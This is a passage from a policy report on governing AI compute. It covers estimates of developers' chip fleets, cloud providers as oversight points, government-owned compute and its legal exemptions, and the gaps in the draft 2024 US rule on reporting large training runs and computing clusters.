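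Even so, when a developer rents its compute, its cloud spending provides a second way to estimate the size of its fleet, which is not available for compute it owns. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's fleet in two ways. OpenAI's own estimate of its electrical power, 1.9 gigawatts, gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Its reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025, combined with the going price of chips, gives 1.64 million. The two estimates were further apart for 2024, at 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

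Google DeepMind pays no rent to an outsider, so its estimate rests on a chain of shares:

- Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which about 69%, or 3.4 million, were probably running.
- Google's chief financial officer has said that around half its machine-learning compute serves the cloud business.
- DeepMind's models might use 35% of the cloud half, for instance when businesses pay to use Gemini, and 57% of the other half.
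- The average of those two shares is 46%, and 46% of 3.4 million is about 1.6 million.

Epoch AI says that estimating DeepMind's two shares required "significant guesswork". It similarly estimates the compute of Meta's laboratory from its share of Meta's fleet, and calls that share "vibe-sy".

Developers that own their compute are not always harder to measure. SpaceXAI has the narrowest range of the five, with a high end 1.3 times the low end, against 1.7 for OpenAI, 2.5 for DeepMind and 2.7 for Meta's laboratory. Nearly all its compute was in two dedicated sites in Memphis that outsiders have studied closely. DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are hard to measure because they share a fleet with very large businesses that have nothing to do with frontier models. Even a full count of Google's chips would not show how many DeepMind uses.

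### Landlords, investors and rivals

Few of these companies fall clearly on one side. *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how closely investments tie them together. Microsoft is one of the largest investors in OpenAI, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have significant stakes in Anthropic. Nvidia has invested in CoreWeave and is becoming a major investor in OpenAI, which is acquiring part of Nvidia's competitor AMD.

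A provider that owns part of its customer has little incentive to report that customer, because it would lose rent and damage its own investment if it cut off the customer's chips. Heim and colleagues worried in 2024 about collusion between close partners for this reason, and such partnerships have become more common since.

SpaceX has different motives as a compute provider, because it rents capacity to Anthropic and Google while SpaceXAI competes with both. That rivalry might make SpaceX quick to report a suspicious training run. It might also tempt SpaceX to use the usage data for competitive advantage, which would give Anthropic good grounds for refusing to share more than billing requires. SpaceX also has a strong reason not to annoy Anthropic, which is paying it up to $15 billion a year. Nobody has tested which of these motives would be strongest.

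The Colossus 1 contract also shows that whether outsiders have records of computing use depends little on the hardware. While xAI ran its own work there, no outsider held any record of what the chips did. Once Anthropic rented the same chips in the same building, its landlord could at least say how many chips it had and for how long. Even then, nobody had a legal duty to run a check, since landlord and tenant are both American.

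Google is the largest owner of AI chips. It also rents computing power to Anthropic, invests in it and competes with it, and rents computing power from SpaceX. Meta signed large deals in late 2025 to rent capacity from Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius, and may start renting out its own. A company that both owns and rents chips can keep a training run it wants to hide on its own chips and send ordinary work to the rented ones. The provider's records would then be accurate but would not show the hidden run. A rule should therefore be tested on each group of chips, because testing it on each company would give Google credit for a screening point that covers only a small part of its computing.

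In some arrangements, it is unclear who the user of the compute is. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own machines and sells access to them, which might take up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet. Epoch AI leaves this out of OpenAI's total because OpenAI does not pay for the chips. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI has not shared in the revenue either. Anthropic has a similar service with its cloud partners but pays for the compute, which comes to about 10% of its total, so Epoch AI counts it as Anthropic's. Unless a reporting duty specified which company must report, each could assume that the other was doing so. The customer checks do not help, because Heim and colleagues exclude services that offer a ready-made model from their definition of a compute provider.

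It can be unclear who owns a data centre's chips, because developers and outside investors often own part of the data centre through a joint venture. Epoch AI therefore assigns chips to whoever seems to control them, without strict legal criteria. Some of xAI's sites are joint ventures, and Hyperion, a data centre that Meta is building, will be one too. If such a venture holds the chips and leases them to Meta, then Meta is formally a customer, but any customer check would be done by a company in which Meta may hold a large stake.

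The *Issues in Science and Technology* article recommends that Congress make Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell their cloud businesses, as earlier laws separated railroads from coal mines. The proposal is meant to increase competition, and the article recommends customer checks on cloud users separately. But if Google had to sell its data centres along with its cloud business, Google DeepMind would become a cloud customer like OpenAI. Its provider would know how much compute it used, and it would easily pass a customer check. The proposal would not cover Meta, which has no cloud business to sell, or SpaceX, which is not on the list.

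### One firm on both sides of the check

Heim and colleagues insist that an AI company should not escape oversight by calling its compute use internal. In a footnote, they apply this even to large owners that keep all their compute for themselves.

Anyone drafting a law should adopt this principle, but it only decides who is covered. The rest of the scheme, which Heim and colleagues describe as a conceptual model and not a finished blueprint, relies on a provider between the regulator and the AI company. The provider secures the models, keeps records, verifies what customers do, and enforces the rules. Each of these jobs is affected differently when the provider and the customer are the same company.

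Security rules work almost as well when the developer owns its compute. Google has at least as much reason to protect Gemini from theft as any cloud provider has to protect a customer's model. The exception is threats from insiders, because the people who control the security also control the model.

Record-keeping also remains possible when a developer owns its compute. Owners need detailed data on their machines to run them, and Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have all published research based on such data from their own clusters. But the developer then holds the records of its own activity. Heim and colleagues expect that in many cases a provider would keep its records to itself and hand them over only when the authorities use an existing legal power to demand them. That can work when the provider is independent of a suspicious customer. When the developer is its own provider, officials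 would need a reason to demand the records, and the developer holds the only records that could give them one.

Verification loses the most when a developer owns its compute. An identity check on oneself is meaningless. Heim and colleagues also suggest that customers declare what a large job is for and that the provider compare the declaration with how the chips behave. Google has the technical skill to do this to its own laboratory, probably better than anyone else could. But the declaration and the comparison would both come from Google, so the comparison would give an outsider no additional reason to believe the declaration.

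A developer that owns its compute would have to enforce the rules on itself. A cloud provider can cut off a customer that breaks the rules, but inside Google, the people who run the data centres would have to take chips away from another division, perhaps in the middle of a project that the chief executive cares about. A company could give a compliance officer the power to do this, and some might, but the chief executive could then replace that officer.

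The clause on internal use brings owners into a scheme in which records exist, but nobody outside the company has a right to see them until something has gone wrong. Owners already pay for the expensive part of oversight, which is measuring what their chips do. The scheme lacks a requirement that they send some of the results to someone outside the company.

### Do governments already know enough about these companies?

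A sceptic could accept all of this and still ask why it matters, since there are only a handful of these owners and they are well known. Five companies hold 71% of the chips, and Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's top four or five customers brought in about half its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. Egan and Heim wanted customer checks partly to find developers that the US government had not heard of, but it already knows about companies like Google.

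The sceptic is right about identity. A law that simply extended customer checks to owners would mostly make companies like Google prove who they are, which would waste everyone's time. The small number of owners also weakens one of the main arguments for using providers as go-betweens. Heim and colleagues point out that one provider typically serves several AI companies and can pick out the few customers large enough to matter, which saves the regulator work. An owner that serves only itself saves the regulator no work, and there are few enough owners for the government to deal with them directly.

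But identifying customers was only part of the purpose of customer checks. Egan and Heim also wanted the government to have early warning of sudden advances, and a list of names gives none. Officials who know that Google owns 5 million H100-equivalents do not know whether DeepMind uses 1 million or 2.5 million of them, or how much of that goes into training, serving customers and running unreleased models inside the company. OpenAI's landlords likewise know how many chips it has but little about what it does with them. Even a complete register of owners would not show how the largest developers use their compute.

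Companies volunteer some of this information. In 2025 OpenAI disclosed its power capacity for the ends of 2023 and 2024, with an estimate for the end of 2025, and a Google executive described the split with the cloud business. The estimates above depend on these statements, but the companies chose to make them, for investors and in whatever units suited them, and either company could stop next year. It can also be unclear what the figures cover. For example, Epoch AI had to decide whether OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts meant the computing equipment alone or the whole facility with its cooling, and put 90% odds on the equipment.

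The sceptic's list also has gaps. Epoch AI says it knows little about the scale of the frontier AI work inside Microsoft and Amazon, and that this work could be quite rich in compute. There are also dozens of smaller cloud companies, as well as firms that buy chips for their own use. Epoch AI puts a significant minority of the world's chips in a category called "Other" and does not try to say which countries the chips are in.

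It is still unclear who owns the compute in that tail. A private company in Texas that bought 100,000 H100s would hold about half a percent of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025, far less than the margin of error in estimates of Google's TPUs. That would still be enough to reach the reporting threshold in the 2023 order. Its suppliers would know about the purchase, but now that the order has been revoked, no federal rule on chips or cloud accounts would require them to tell anyone.

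## Testing the rules on governments that own their compute

Governments own much less AI compute than companies do. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues sorted about 500 AI supercomputers by owner. The public sector's share of their combined performance, including universities, fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in early 2025. Companies' share rose from less than 40% to about 80%, and joint public and private projects made up the remainder.

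The paper estimates that it covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputers. It probably covers governments better than companies, because governments publish more about their machines. Governments' true share is therefore likely below 15%, unless they hold a lot of uncounted classified compute.

Epoch AI also gives a private share of 80% for 2025, but that figure comes from the same dataset. Its later estimates of who owns the world's chips have no category for governments, though they do limit how large the government share could be. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, which would leave 29% for states, universities, smaller cloud companies and every firm in China combined.

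Even a small share of computing power matters when its owner also commands the army and the police, and a government can rent computing power it does not own. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes a state's control over AI as ranging from full domestic control to "managed interdependence with foreign providers". The rules that can affect a state depend largely on where it gets its chips.

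| How the state gets its compute | Example | Owner and operator | Size | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys at home and writes the export rules | Frontier, Tennessee | US Department of Energy; UT-Battelle, a contractor, runs the laboratory | 38,000 chips, 40 MW | In service by June 2022 |
| Imports chips | Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | G42 builds the campus; several US companies help to operate it | 1 GW, within a planned 5 GW campus | Announced May 2025 |
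| Can make its own chips | Sunway OceanLight, China | Chinese state; few details public | 108,000 chips | In service by June 2021 |
| Rents from private suppliers | IndiaAI Mission, third tender | Private bidders own and run the chips; the mission pays for access | 3,850 GPUs and 1,050 Google TPUs | 2025 |

### The state that writes the export rules

Frontier was the world's leading AI supercomputer in mid-2022 and still led a year later, according to Pilz and colleagues. Government machines have since fallen well behind. The largest known public AI supercomputer in March 2025 was El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California. It was about as fast as 44,000 H100s and had 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists one more large American machine, Aurora.

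None of these machines went through a screening point. The Department of Energy took delivery inside the United States, so nothing was exported, and it didn't open a cloud account. Even if a law required BIS to examine the Energy Department's purchases, one part of the executive branch would only be checking another.

The laboratories still publish the size and cost of these machines, but outsiders know much less about what the machines are used for. El Capitan's speed is public, for example, but its main job is classified work on the American nuclear stockpile.

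Classified cloud capacity is harder to see. In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle a shared cloud contract, with a ceiling of $9 billion, for work at every level of classification. The companies own the machines, so in principle they have records of how much computing power the Pentagon uses. Those records are presumably classified too, and the number of AI chips involved is not public.

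### A state that imports its chips

The presidents of the United States and the UAE attended the unveiling of the Abu Dhabi campus in May 2025. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, is to build it. Stargate UAE, the 1-gigawatt part, is meant for OpenAI. Epoch AI lists both as joint public and private projects. By Epoch's very rough conversion, the finished campus would have 20 million H100-equivalents, more than the 16 million it estimates were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. The campus is due to be completed in about 2030, but much of it may never be built.

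American officials have several chances to examine a project like this before the chips arrive. The chips need an American licence, unless the transaction involves only preapproved entities. In November 2025 the Commerce Department announced that G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, could each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if they met its security and reporting requirements. The new data-centre control also requires the seller to find out whether Chinese companies rent there.

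These conditions mostly concern who else might get access to the chips. They address reasonably well an American official's worry that chips in Abu Dhabi will end up serving a laboratory in Beijing, but they have much less to do with what the owner does. For example, an Emirati security service might begin using G42's machines to watch the country's own residents. A licence can restrict how the holder uses the chips, and a forbidden change of use would count as an in-country transfer. But BIS would have to hear about it, most likely from the operator, and few operators would report their own government to a foreign one.

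Gulf buyers can also quickly reach the scale of the American laboratories. Humain planned a first phase of 18,000 GB300 chips, part of a project of up to 500 megawatts over five years. Epoch AI counts each such chip as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so the first phase alone would come to about 45,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the same as the El Capitan supercomputer.

Friendlier importers face even fewer questions. Nvidia chips going to Germany need no destination licence. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking pools publicly owned supercomputers across EU member states, and how a 2024 amendment added "AI Factories", which offer this capacity for AI training. Under the data-centre control, a seller of chips for such a machine would have to consider little more than Chinese tenants. Singapore is in between. Advanced chips have needed a licence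 to enter the country since November 2026, and its government has committed S$270 million to expanding its National Supercomputing Centre and related training.

### A state that makes its own chips

Sunway OceanLight was the first known AI supercomputer with more than 100,000 AI chips and the fastest of its time, although its speed equalled only about 6,000 H100s. Pilz and colleagues hesitated to include it because its processors mostly do the work of a central processor. They give no figures for its power or cost.

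A computer built from Chinese chips is not subject to American licensing. The United States and its allies can only act earlier, starting with the equipment that makes chips. Pilz and colleagues write that China's chip production has been severely hampered because it cannot produce or import the most important lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The foundry rule of January 2025 applies one step later, when a Chinese designer tries to have its chips made in Taiwan.

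These controls reduce the number of chips China has, but they involve no examination of the Chinese state, and a ministry in Beijing that has obtained chips can use them as it likes. The controls may even reduce what outsiders know. An Nvidia chip sold to a Chinese buyer shows up in Nvidia's accounts, while a domestic chip that replaces it shows up, if at all, in analysts' estimates. This is a drawback for anyone who also wants to monitor Chinese compute, but it is not a good argument against the controls, whose purpose is to slow China down.

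Outsiders cannot tell how much of China's compute the state holds. Epoch AI's category for China covers chips that Epoch infers were sold to companies based there. The category does not imply government ownership, and it leaves out smuggled chips. The distinction between state and company ownership may not matter much anyway, because the Chinese government can direct a company's work.

### A state that rents

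India's government has mostly obtained compute by tender. *Sovereign AI* (2025) describes the IndiaAI Mission, a 103.72 billion rupee programme that covers computing, models and safety. The mission's third tender added 3,850 GPUs and 1,050 of Google's Trillium TPUs, far fewer than the 200,000 chips in Colossus.

A customer check would find nothing wrong here and would be as uninformative as one on OpenAI. The customer is the government of India, its purposes include building models in Indian languages, and the limit on Chinese tenants does not apply to it.

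A government that rents compute leaves records with the supplier, as a private developer does. But nobody has to pass those records on, and a government, unlike other tenants, can make it a crime to share them.

### Where the law exempts the state

The rules about chips and accounts miss governments because nothing triggers those rules. Laws that regulate the AI itself could in principle reach a state, and the EU's AI Act does apply to public bodies. However, its Article 2 excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exclusion applies to any type of organisation, including private contractors as well as armies. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), but the amended text in *Article 2 Scope* keeps the 2024 wording of the exclusion.

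The exclusion is broader than the European Commission's summary of the law suggests. The summary mentions systems "exclusively designed" for these purposes, but Article 2 also excludes an ordinary commercial system that a security agency uses only for them. Recital 24, reproduced by the German data-protection consultancy DATUREX, confirms that a system sold for civilian purposes falls outside the Act when someone uses it for military ones.

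Two lesser-known exclusions in Article 2 may matter as much as the national security exclusion to a state with a supercomputer. The Act does not apply to AI systems or models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. A government laboratory could therefore train a very large model for science, or keep one in development for years, without needing the national security exclusion.

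*The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), by Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, describes limits on the security exclusion. If police also use the system for law enforcement, the Act applies to that use. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that the national security exception in EU law covers only activity that governments carry out without private companies, and the Act's wording arguably conflicts with that ruling. EU data protection law still applies when an agency works with personal data that companies collected. But no court had tested the exclusion when Vogiatzoglou wrote, and until one does, the member states, which wanted the exclusion, and the Commission decide how far it goes.

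The American case is less clear. In September 2024 BIS published a draft rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), to carry out the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110. It applied to "covered U.S. persons", which included citizens, permanent residents, individuals located in the United States and any entity "organized under the laws of the United States". The definition does not mention federal agencies.

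The better reading is that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not mean to include government agencies, although a lawyer could argue that an agency is an entity organised under American law because Congress creates agencies by statute. The same part of the regulations already defined "person", in eCFR's *§ 702.6 Definitions*, to expressly include the US government and any of its departments, agencies or commissions. BIS left those words out when it wrote the new term. It also expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". BIS could have included agencies, because its surveys of American industry can already collect information from government sources.

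UT-Battelle, a limited liability company, runs Oak Ridge as a contractor for the Department of Energy. The draft applied to anyone "coming into possession of" a large enough cluster, so UT-Battelle might have had to report a machine that the department did not have to.

The order's threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second would have excluded El Capitan, the largest known government machine of early 2025, even if the rule had named federal agencies. El Capitan has 22% of Colossus's computing power, or about 4.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. It would still have fallen short if the count had used 8-bit operations, which run about twice as fast. A successor two or three times as fast would have been covered. The draft lost its basis when the order was revoked.

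### Why a supplier is a weak check on a government

If no law requires checks on the state, the companies that supply its chips, data centres and models might still refuse to help with something outrageous. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that they are badly placed to refuse. Governments will use the most capable systems where they alone hold power, in the military, intelligence, surveillance and the harsher side of law enforcement. Anthropic's Claude was reportedly involved in the American raid on Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela and in targeting during the fighting with Iran.

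Contracts for this kind of work often require zero data retention, meaning the supplier keeps no copy of the customer's questions or the model's answers and so cannot review them later. A cloud provider would still have its billing records, but these wouldn't show what the chips were used for, since the same number of chips can translate intercepted phone calls or draw up lists of political opponents.

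Suppliers are also less free to refuse a government than a bank is to turn away a dubious client, because the government is both a large customer and their regulator. It can prosecute an employee who discloses secrets, and it can take its business to a rival. One company's refusal may still be useful, since it delays the government and draws attention. Forethought notes that a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War put autonomous weapons and surveillance on Congress's agenda.

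The problem is more serious if AI also replaces the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. In 2024 several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, which Forethought thinks probably prevented a worse catastrophe. The difficulty of getting a large bureaucracy to act has also restrained leaders, and AI could remove much of that difficulty. Forethought adds that making AI obedient would not help, because a perfectly obedient system would also obey someone staging a coup.

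There is a good case on the other side. Voters can remove an elected government, but not the head of a technology company. Governments also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. A foreign intelligence service that knew how much compute its American counterpart had, and when that compute was in heavy use, could learn something about which codes were at risk or which operations were coming. And democracies already have legislative committees, courts and auditors that review secret programmes. After the Church Committee exposed abuses by American intelligence agencies in the 1970s, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which created a special court that still reviews surveillance requests.

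This justifies keeping secrets from the public and from other countries, but not from overseers with security clearances. Forethought's complaint is that legislatures often lack the access and capacity for such oversight. The two positions are closer than they look, since Forethought wants to strengthen the same institutions that its opponents would rely on. The argument from elections does not apply to Abu Dhabi or Beijing, where voters cannot remove the government.

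Forethought also concedes that some of its rules could slow AI adoption by democracies that have to compete with foreign powers, and it favours rules that add protection without reducing capability much. Counting a government's chips should easily meet that standard, but it is less clear whether restricting what a military model may do would.

### Legislative and audit access

The most practical remedy for a democracy is to give its own overseers a right to see government compute. For the United States, Forethought proposes comprehensive logs of government AI use, kept as federal records. It also wants the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, to have more capacity to examine AI in national security, and whistleblowers who take classified concerns to Congress to have legal protection. Under its proposal, software would flag suspicious behaviour by AI systems to an outside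 body, such as the surveillance court or a congressional committee.

A register of compute would cost little to add. Each agency would give the GAO a list of its machines and cloud contracts, classified where necessary, and the auditor could compare it with purchase records and suppliers' invoices. This would show how much capacity the executive has and reveal any cluster that Congress hadn't been told about. The auditor could then use the logs to see what the capacity was used for. Forethought argues that AI systems are easier to audit this way than human officials, because they write out much of their reasoning and create records that other AI systems can search. Nobody has yet shown that this works on a large classified system, and Forethought calls for pilots.

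A leader planning something illegal could tell an agency to switch off logging on its own machines. If an independent body received the logs in real time, a sudden gap would at least be a warning.

Such rules have some chance of passing. Congress passes few laws, but it has to pass defence and intelligence bills every year, and Forethought sees these as the natural place to include them. If the president's opponents control Congress, they have a motive to scrutinise the executive closely, but his allies may not use the same legal rights.

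### Conditions on chips between governments

An exporting government can make its licences depend on how a foreign state uses the chips. Its bargaining power is greatest before delivery, but chips for large projects arrive in stages. A state that has 1 gigawatt of a planned 5-gigawatt campus needs the exporter's cooperation for years. The exporter could require the state to declare its total capacity, admit inspectors or keep certain uses off the imported machines, and could withhold the next shipment if the state refused.

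However, exporters bargain for their own interests. The conditions that BIS has imposed so far aim mainly at keeping chips away from China. Pilz and colleagues note that the United States could block chips for foreign projects that threatened its dominance in computing, which is a different motive from protecting the people under an importing government. A state that resents the conditions can also turn to Chinese suppliers as they improve. And the United States attaches no such conditions to itself, so this remedy doesn't cover the Department of Energy or the Pentagon.

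### Mutual declarations

States could instead declare their largest AI sites to each other, listing each site's capacity and operator. They could then check each other's lists against independent evidence, such as satellite images and chip sales. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments gather intelligence on other countries' AI compute, partly because this could make future agreements easier to verify.

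Civilian machines would be the easiest place to start, since governments already publish much of the relevant information. EuroHPC goes further, because its member states pool their machines and so must know about each other's share. The remedy matters most for military machines, which states also have the strongest motive to lie about.

Estimates of a country's total computing power are also too uncertain for a declaration to expose a hidden cluster. Pilz and colleagues counted about 110,000 H100-equivalents in China in March 2025 and thought the true figure for any country was probably five to ten times their count. For China, that gives a range of 550,000 to 1.1 million. The gap between those figures equals about a dozen El Capitans, so a government could leave several machines of that size off its declaration without arousing suspicion. Until estimates improve, declarations would mainly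 help states that want to reassure each other.

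## Drafting a reporting duty for compute owners

A law can require compute owners to report what they own, without waiting for a sale or a new account. The United States formally had such a requirement from October 2023 to January 2025, and BIS drafted a detailed rule to implement it. That draft is still the best precedent for a new rule, partly because its gaps are easy to see.

### Two duties in one order

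Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to impose separate reporting duties on AI developers and on holders of large computing clusters.

The developer duty applied to companies building, or showing an intent to build, "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. The companies had to keep the government informed about their training activities, who held the finished model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find its flaws.

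The cluster duty applied to companies, individuals and other organisations that "acquire, develop, or possess a potential large-scale computing cluster". They had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power. Because the duty covered possession, a company that had bought its chips years earlier would have to report its cluster even if it rented the chips to nobody and trained nothing on them.

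The order also set thresholds that applied until Commerce wrote its own. The reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also covered clusters that stood in a single data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

BIS first used the order on 26 January 2024, when it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. An owner that used a large cluster for other work may never have received the survey. In September 2024 BIS proposed to replace the survey with regular reports.

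### Who would have reported

The draft rule in the Federal Register (2024) covered companies incorporated in the United States, including their foreign branches, wherever their machines were. A California company running machines in Johor through a branch would have had to report them, but if a Malaysian subsidiary held the machines, the parent could have argued that it had nothing to report. The draft also covered individuals located in the United States but not foreign companies located there, so a foreign company that directly owned a cluster in Texas would not have had to report it. Most foreign companies would probably use an American subsidiary, which the draft did cover.

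A better clause would cover anyone who owns or controls a large cluster inside the country, and any domestic company that controls one abroad, including through subsidiaries and joint ventures. This clause would also settle who reports for a data centre like Meta's Hyperion, where a joint venture may hold the chips.

### Why 10²⁰ operations per second means about 100,000 H100s

At the usual figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second for each H100, the cluster threshold is 100,000 chips, but the exact count depends on the number format. On 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, an H100 peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second, so it takes about 101,000 chips to reach the threshold. On 8-bit numbers it peaks at 1,979 trillion, so 50,500 chips are enough.

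The draft referred to "integer or floating-point operations" without naming a format. The words "for AI training" suggest 16-bit operations, and lawyers for a company with 70,000 H100s would read them that way. TPP, the measure in the chip export rules, avoids the problem because it is almost the same for 8-bit and 16-bit operations. A hundred thousand H100s have about 1.58 billion TPP, about 130 times the threshold for Chinese tenants of foreign data centres.

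BIS did settle two other counting questions, each of which can change the result by a factor of two. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Companies also had to leave out "sparsity", a feature that lets a chip skip multiplications by zero and can double its advertised speed.

BIS also changed the order's network condition. It raised the minimum link speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data centre. Machines had to be "transitively connected", meaning that each could reach the others through a chain of fast links. Two neighbouring buildings with a fast connection would therefore have counted as one cluster, which was a clear improvement on the order.

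But an owner could still have avoided the rule by keeping its clusters apart. A company with 90,000 H100s in Texas and 90,000 in Ohio, connected only by slow links, would have had no reportable cluster. The slow links would hamper a single enormous training run but would hardly affect inference, because a company can answer thousands of requests on separate machines. An owner could therefore run an unreleased model for its own purposes on a very large scale.

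### When BIS would have heard

Notifications were due by email on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. Each had to list any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or any new cluster above the threshold, that the company planned in the following six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to supply missing information and seven to clarify an answer.

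If its plans change, however, a company could finish a run before reporting it. Suppose it decides on 16 April to start a run on a cluster that is just large enough to report. At peak speed the cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. At a third of peak speed it would take five weeks and finish in late May. The company would notify BIS on 15 July, and its detailed answers could arrive in mid-August, almost three months after the run ended.

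The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a non-profit that worries about losing control of advanced AI, saw that this would reward companies for starting risky runs just after a deadline. It proposed that companies report unplanned runs promptly, for example within one business week. It also wanted BIS to tie the reporting interval to the typical length of a large training run, so that reports would come more often if runs became shorter. Chaudhry (2024) asked for the same one-week limit when a model shows unexpected dangerous abilities, in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from technology.

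The draft was weaker on clusters that already existed. The order covered anyone who possessed a cluster, but the operative text of the draft covered only the events of "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one. An owner that had finished building and was not planning a very large run could therefore affirm that it had no "applicable activities". After seven such quarters in a row, it could stop reporting to BIS altogether, even though its cluster was still running. In its introduction to the rule, BIS instead describes companies filing for as long as they meet the reporting requirements, but a company would follow the operative text if that suited it.

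### The questions

BIS would have had to ask about the company's training activities, model weights, red-team results and any other matter of safety or national security. The list was not exhaustive, so BIS could also have asked about anything else.

None of the listed topics covered the clusters themselves, even though the order had required companies to report each cluster's location and computing power. MIRI recommended a fifth topic on the "location, capabilities, usage, and security" of clusters, and its suggested questions come closer to owner oversight than anything in the draft. Owners would list their chips by type and number, describe the connections between them, and report electricity use and planned expansions. They would also name the recipients of any hardware they had sold in the past six months and say how much of each cluster they used for training, inference and work unrelated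 to AI.

The last item matters most because an owner may keep the same hardware for years while completely changing its use, and a report listing only hardware would miss that.

### Burden and secrecy

BIS expected up to 15 companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports, or about 333 hours each. Industry groups thought this far too low. In *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce explained that a company would have to coordinate its infrastructure, modelling, testing, business and legal teams. The Chamber wanted annual reports. CCIA (2024), a trade association of computer, internet and telecommunications companies, wanted them once or twice a year, with 60 days for companies to answer questions.

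None of the groups offered its own estimate. If BIS's estimate was ten times too low, each company would need about 3,300 hours a year, or less than two full-time employees, a small cost for an organisation with 100,000 AI chips. SIIA, the software industry's trade association, also raised concerns about start-ups in *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), but few start-ups come close to the thresholds.

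In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, Omaar (2024) objected that a compute threshold may miss strong models that needed less computing, and could burden open-source projects. MIRI accepted much of the first point, citing an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, but still thought compute was the best measure available. The objection applies mainly to the training trigger, because a cluster threshold measures an owner's capacity, which does not depend on guessing how good a model will be.

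Several industry groups were right to ask whether a company must keep reporting a cluster it has already reported. CCIA proposed that the owner only affirm that the cluster is still operating. That is reasonable for the buildings and chips, but not for how they are used. A workable compromise would be a short quarterly table of chips and usage, a long questionnaire once a year, and a notice within a week of any unplanned run. The owner's systems can generate much of the table.

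SIIA also pointed out that encrypting an attachment and emailing the password separately gives both to anyone who breaks into the inbox. It recommended a secure portal and isolated storage. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and CCIA asked BIS to exempt the reports from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records.

### Doubts about the legal basis

BIS relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President collect information, inspect premises and take sworn testimony where "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act. The President had delegated this power to the Commerce Department. BIS argued that the armed forces and their suppliers would come to depend on advanced AI, so the government needed to know which companies could build it and whether it was safe.

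The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, called this a misuse of emergency powers and demanded that BIS withdraw the rule. According to Bullock's *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024), the government had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of an industry, including one of artificial intelligence in 1994, and an indefinite series of reports was new. President George H. W. Bush had complained in 1992 that such surveys in peacetime would intrude on American businesses. Bullock still thought the rule lawful, because the Act's definition of national defence is broad enough to include critical infrastructure and nothing in section 705 limits the government to a single survey.

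Bullock also noted that the companies best placed to sue showed no sign of doing so. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI objected to mandatory reporting itself. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year and more time to answer, and OpenAI asked BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security.

The statute is a weaker basis for supervising compute owners. Under a defence production law, BIS can easily justify asking whether the defence industry can get reliable AI. It is harder to justify asking how many people inside a company can use its unreleased model, in case one of them is planning to seize power. A court that accepted BIS's reasons for the first question might not accept them for the second.

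### After January 2025

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the instruction to collect the reports. BIS does not appear to have finalised the draft, and it is unclear whether BIS formally withdrew it. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the draft as not finalised in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), but the entry relies on a copy from November 2024, before the revocation. Readers can check the rule's status in the federal regulatory agenda under its identification number, RIN 0694-AJ55.

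The answer makes little practical difference, because a proposed rule binds nobody. Section 705 remained after the order ended, so a later president could require reports again without asking Congress, as long as the Act, which Congress has to renew periodically, is in force.

Bullock wrote in October 2024 that the reporting requirements would remain unless the next administration scrapped them. Less than three months later, the new administration revoked the executive order that created them. A president should not be able to revoke alone a duty meant to restrain presidents as well as companies, so it needs an act of Congress.

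### Chip, cluster or run

The order had separate triggers for clusters and training runs. A law could also start from individual chips.

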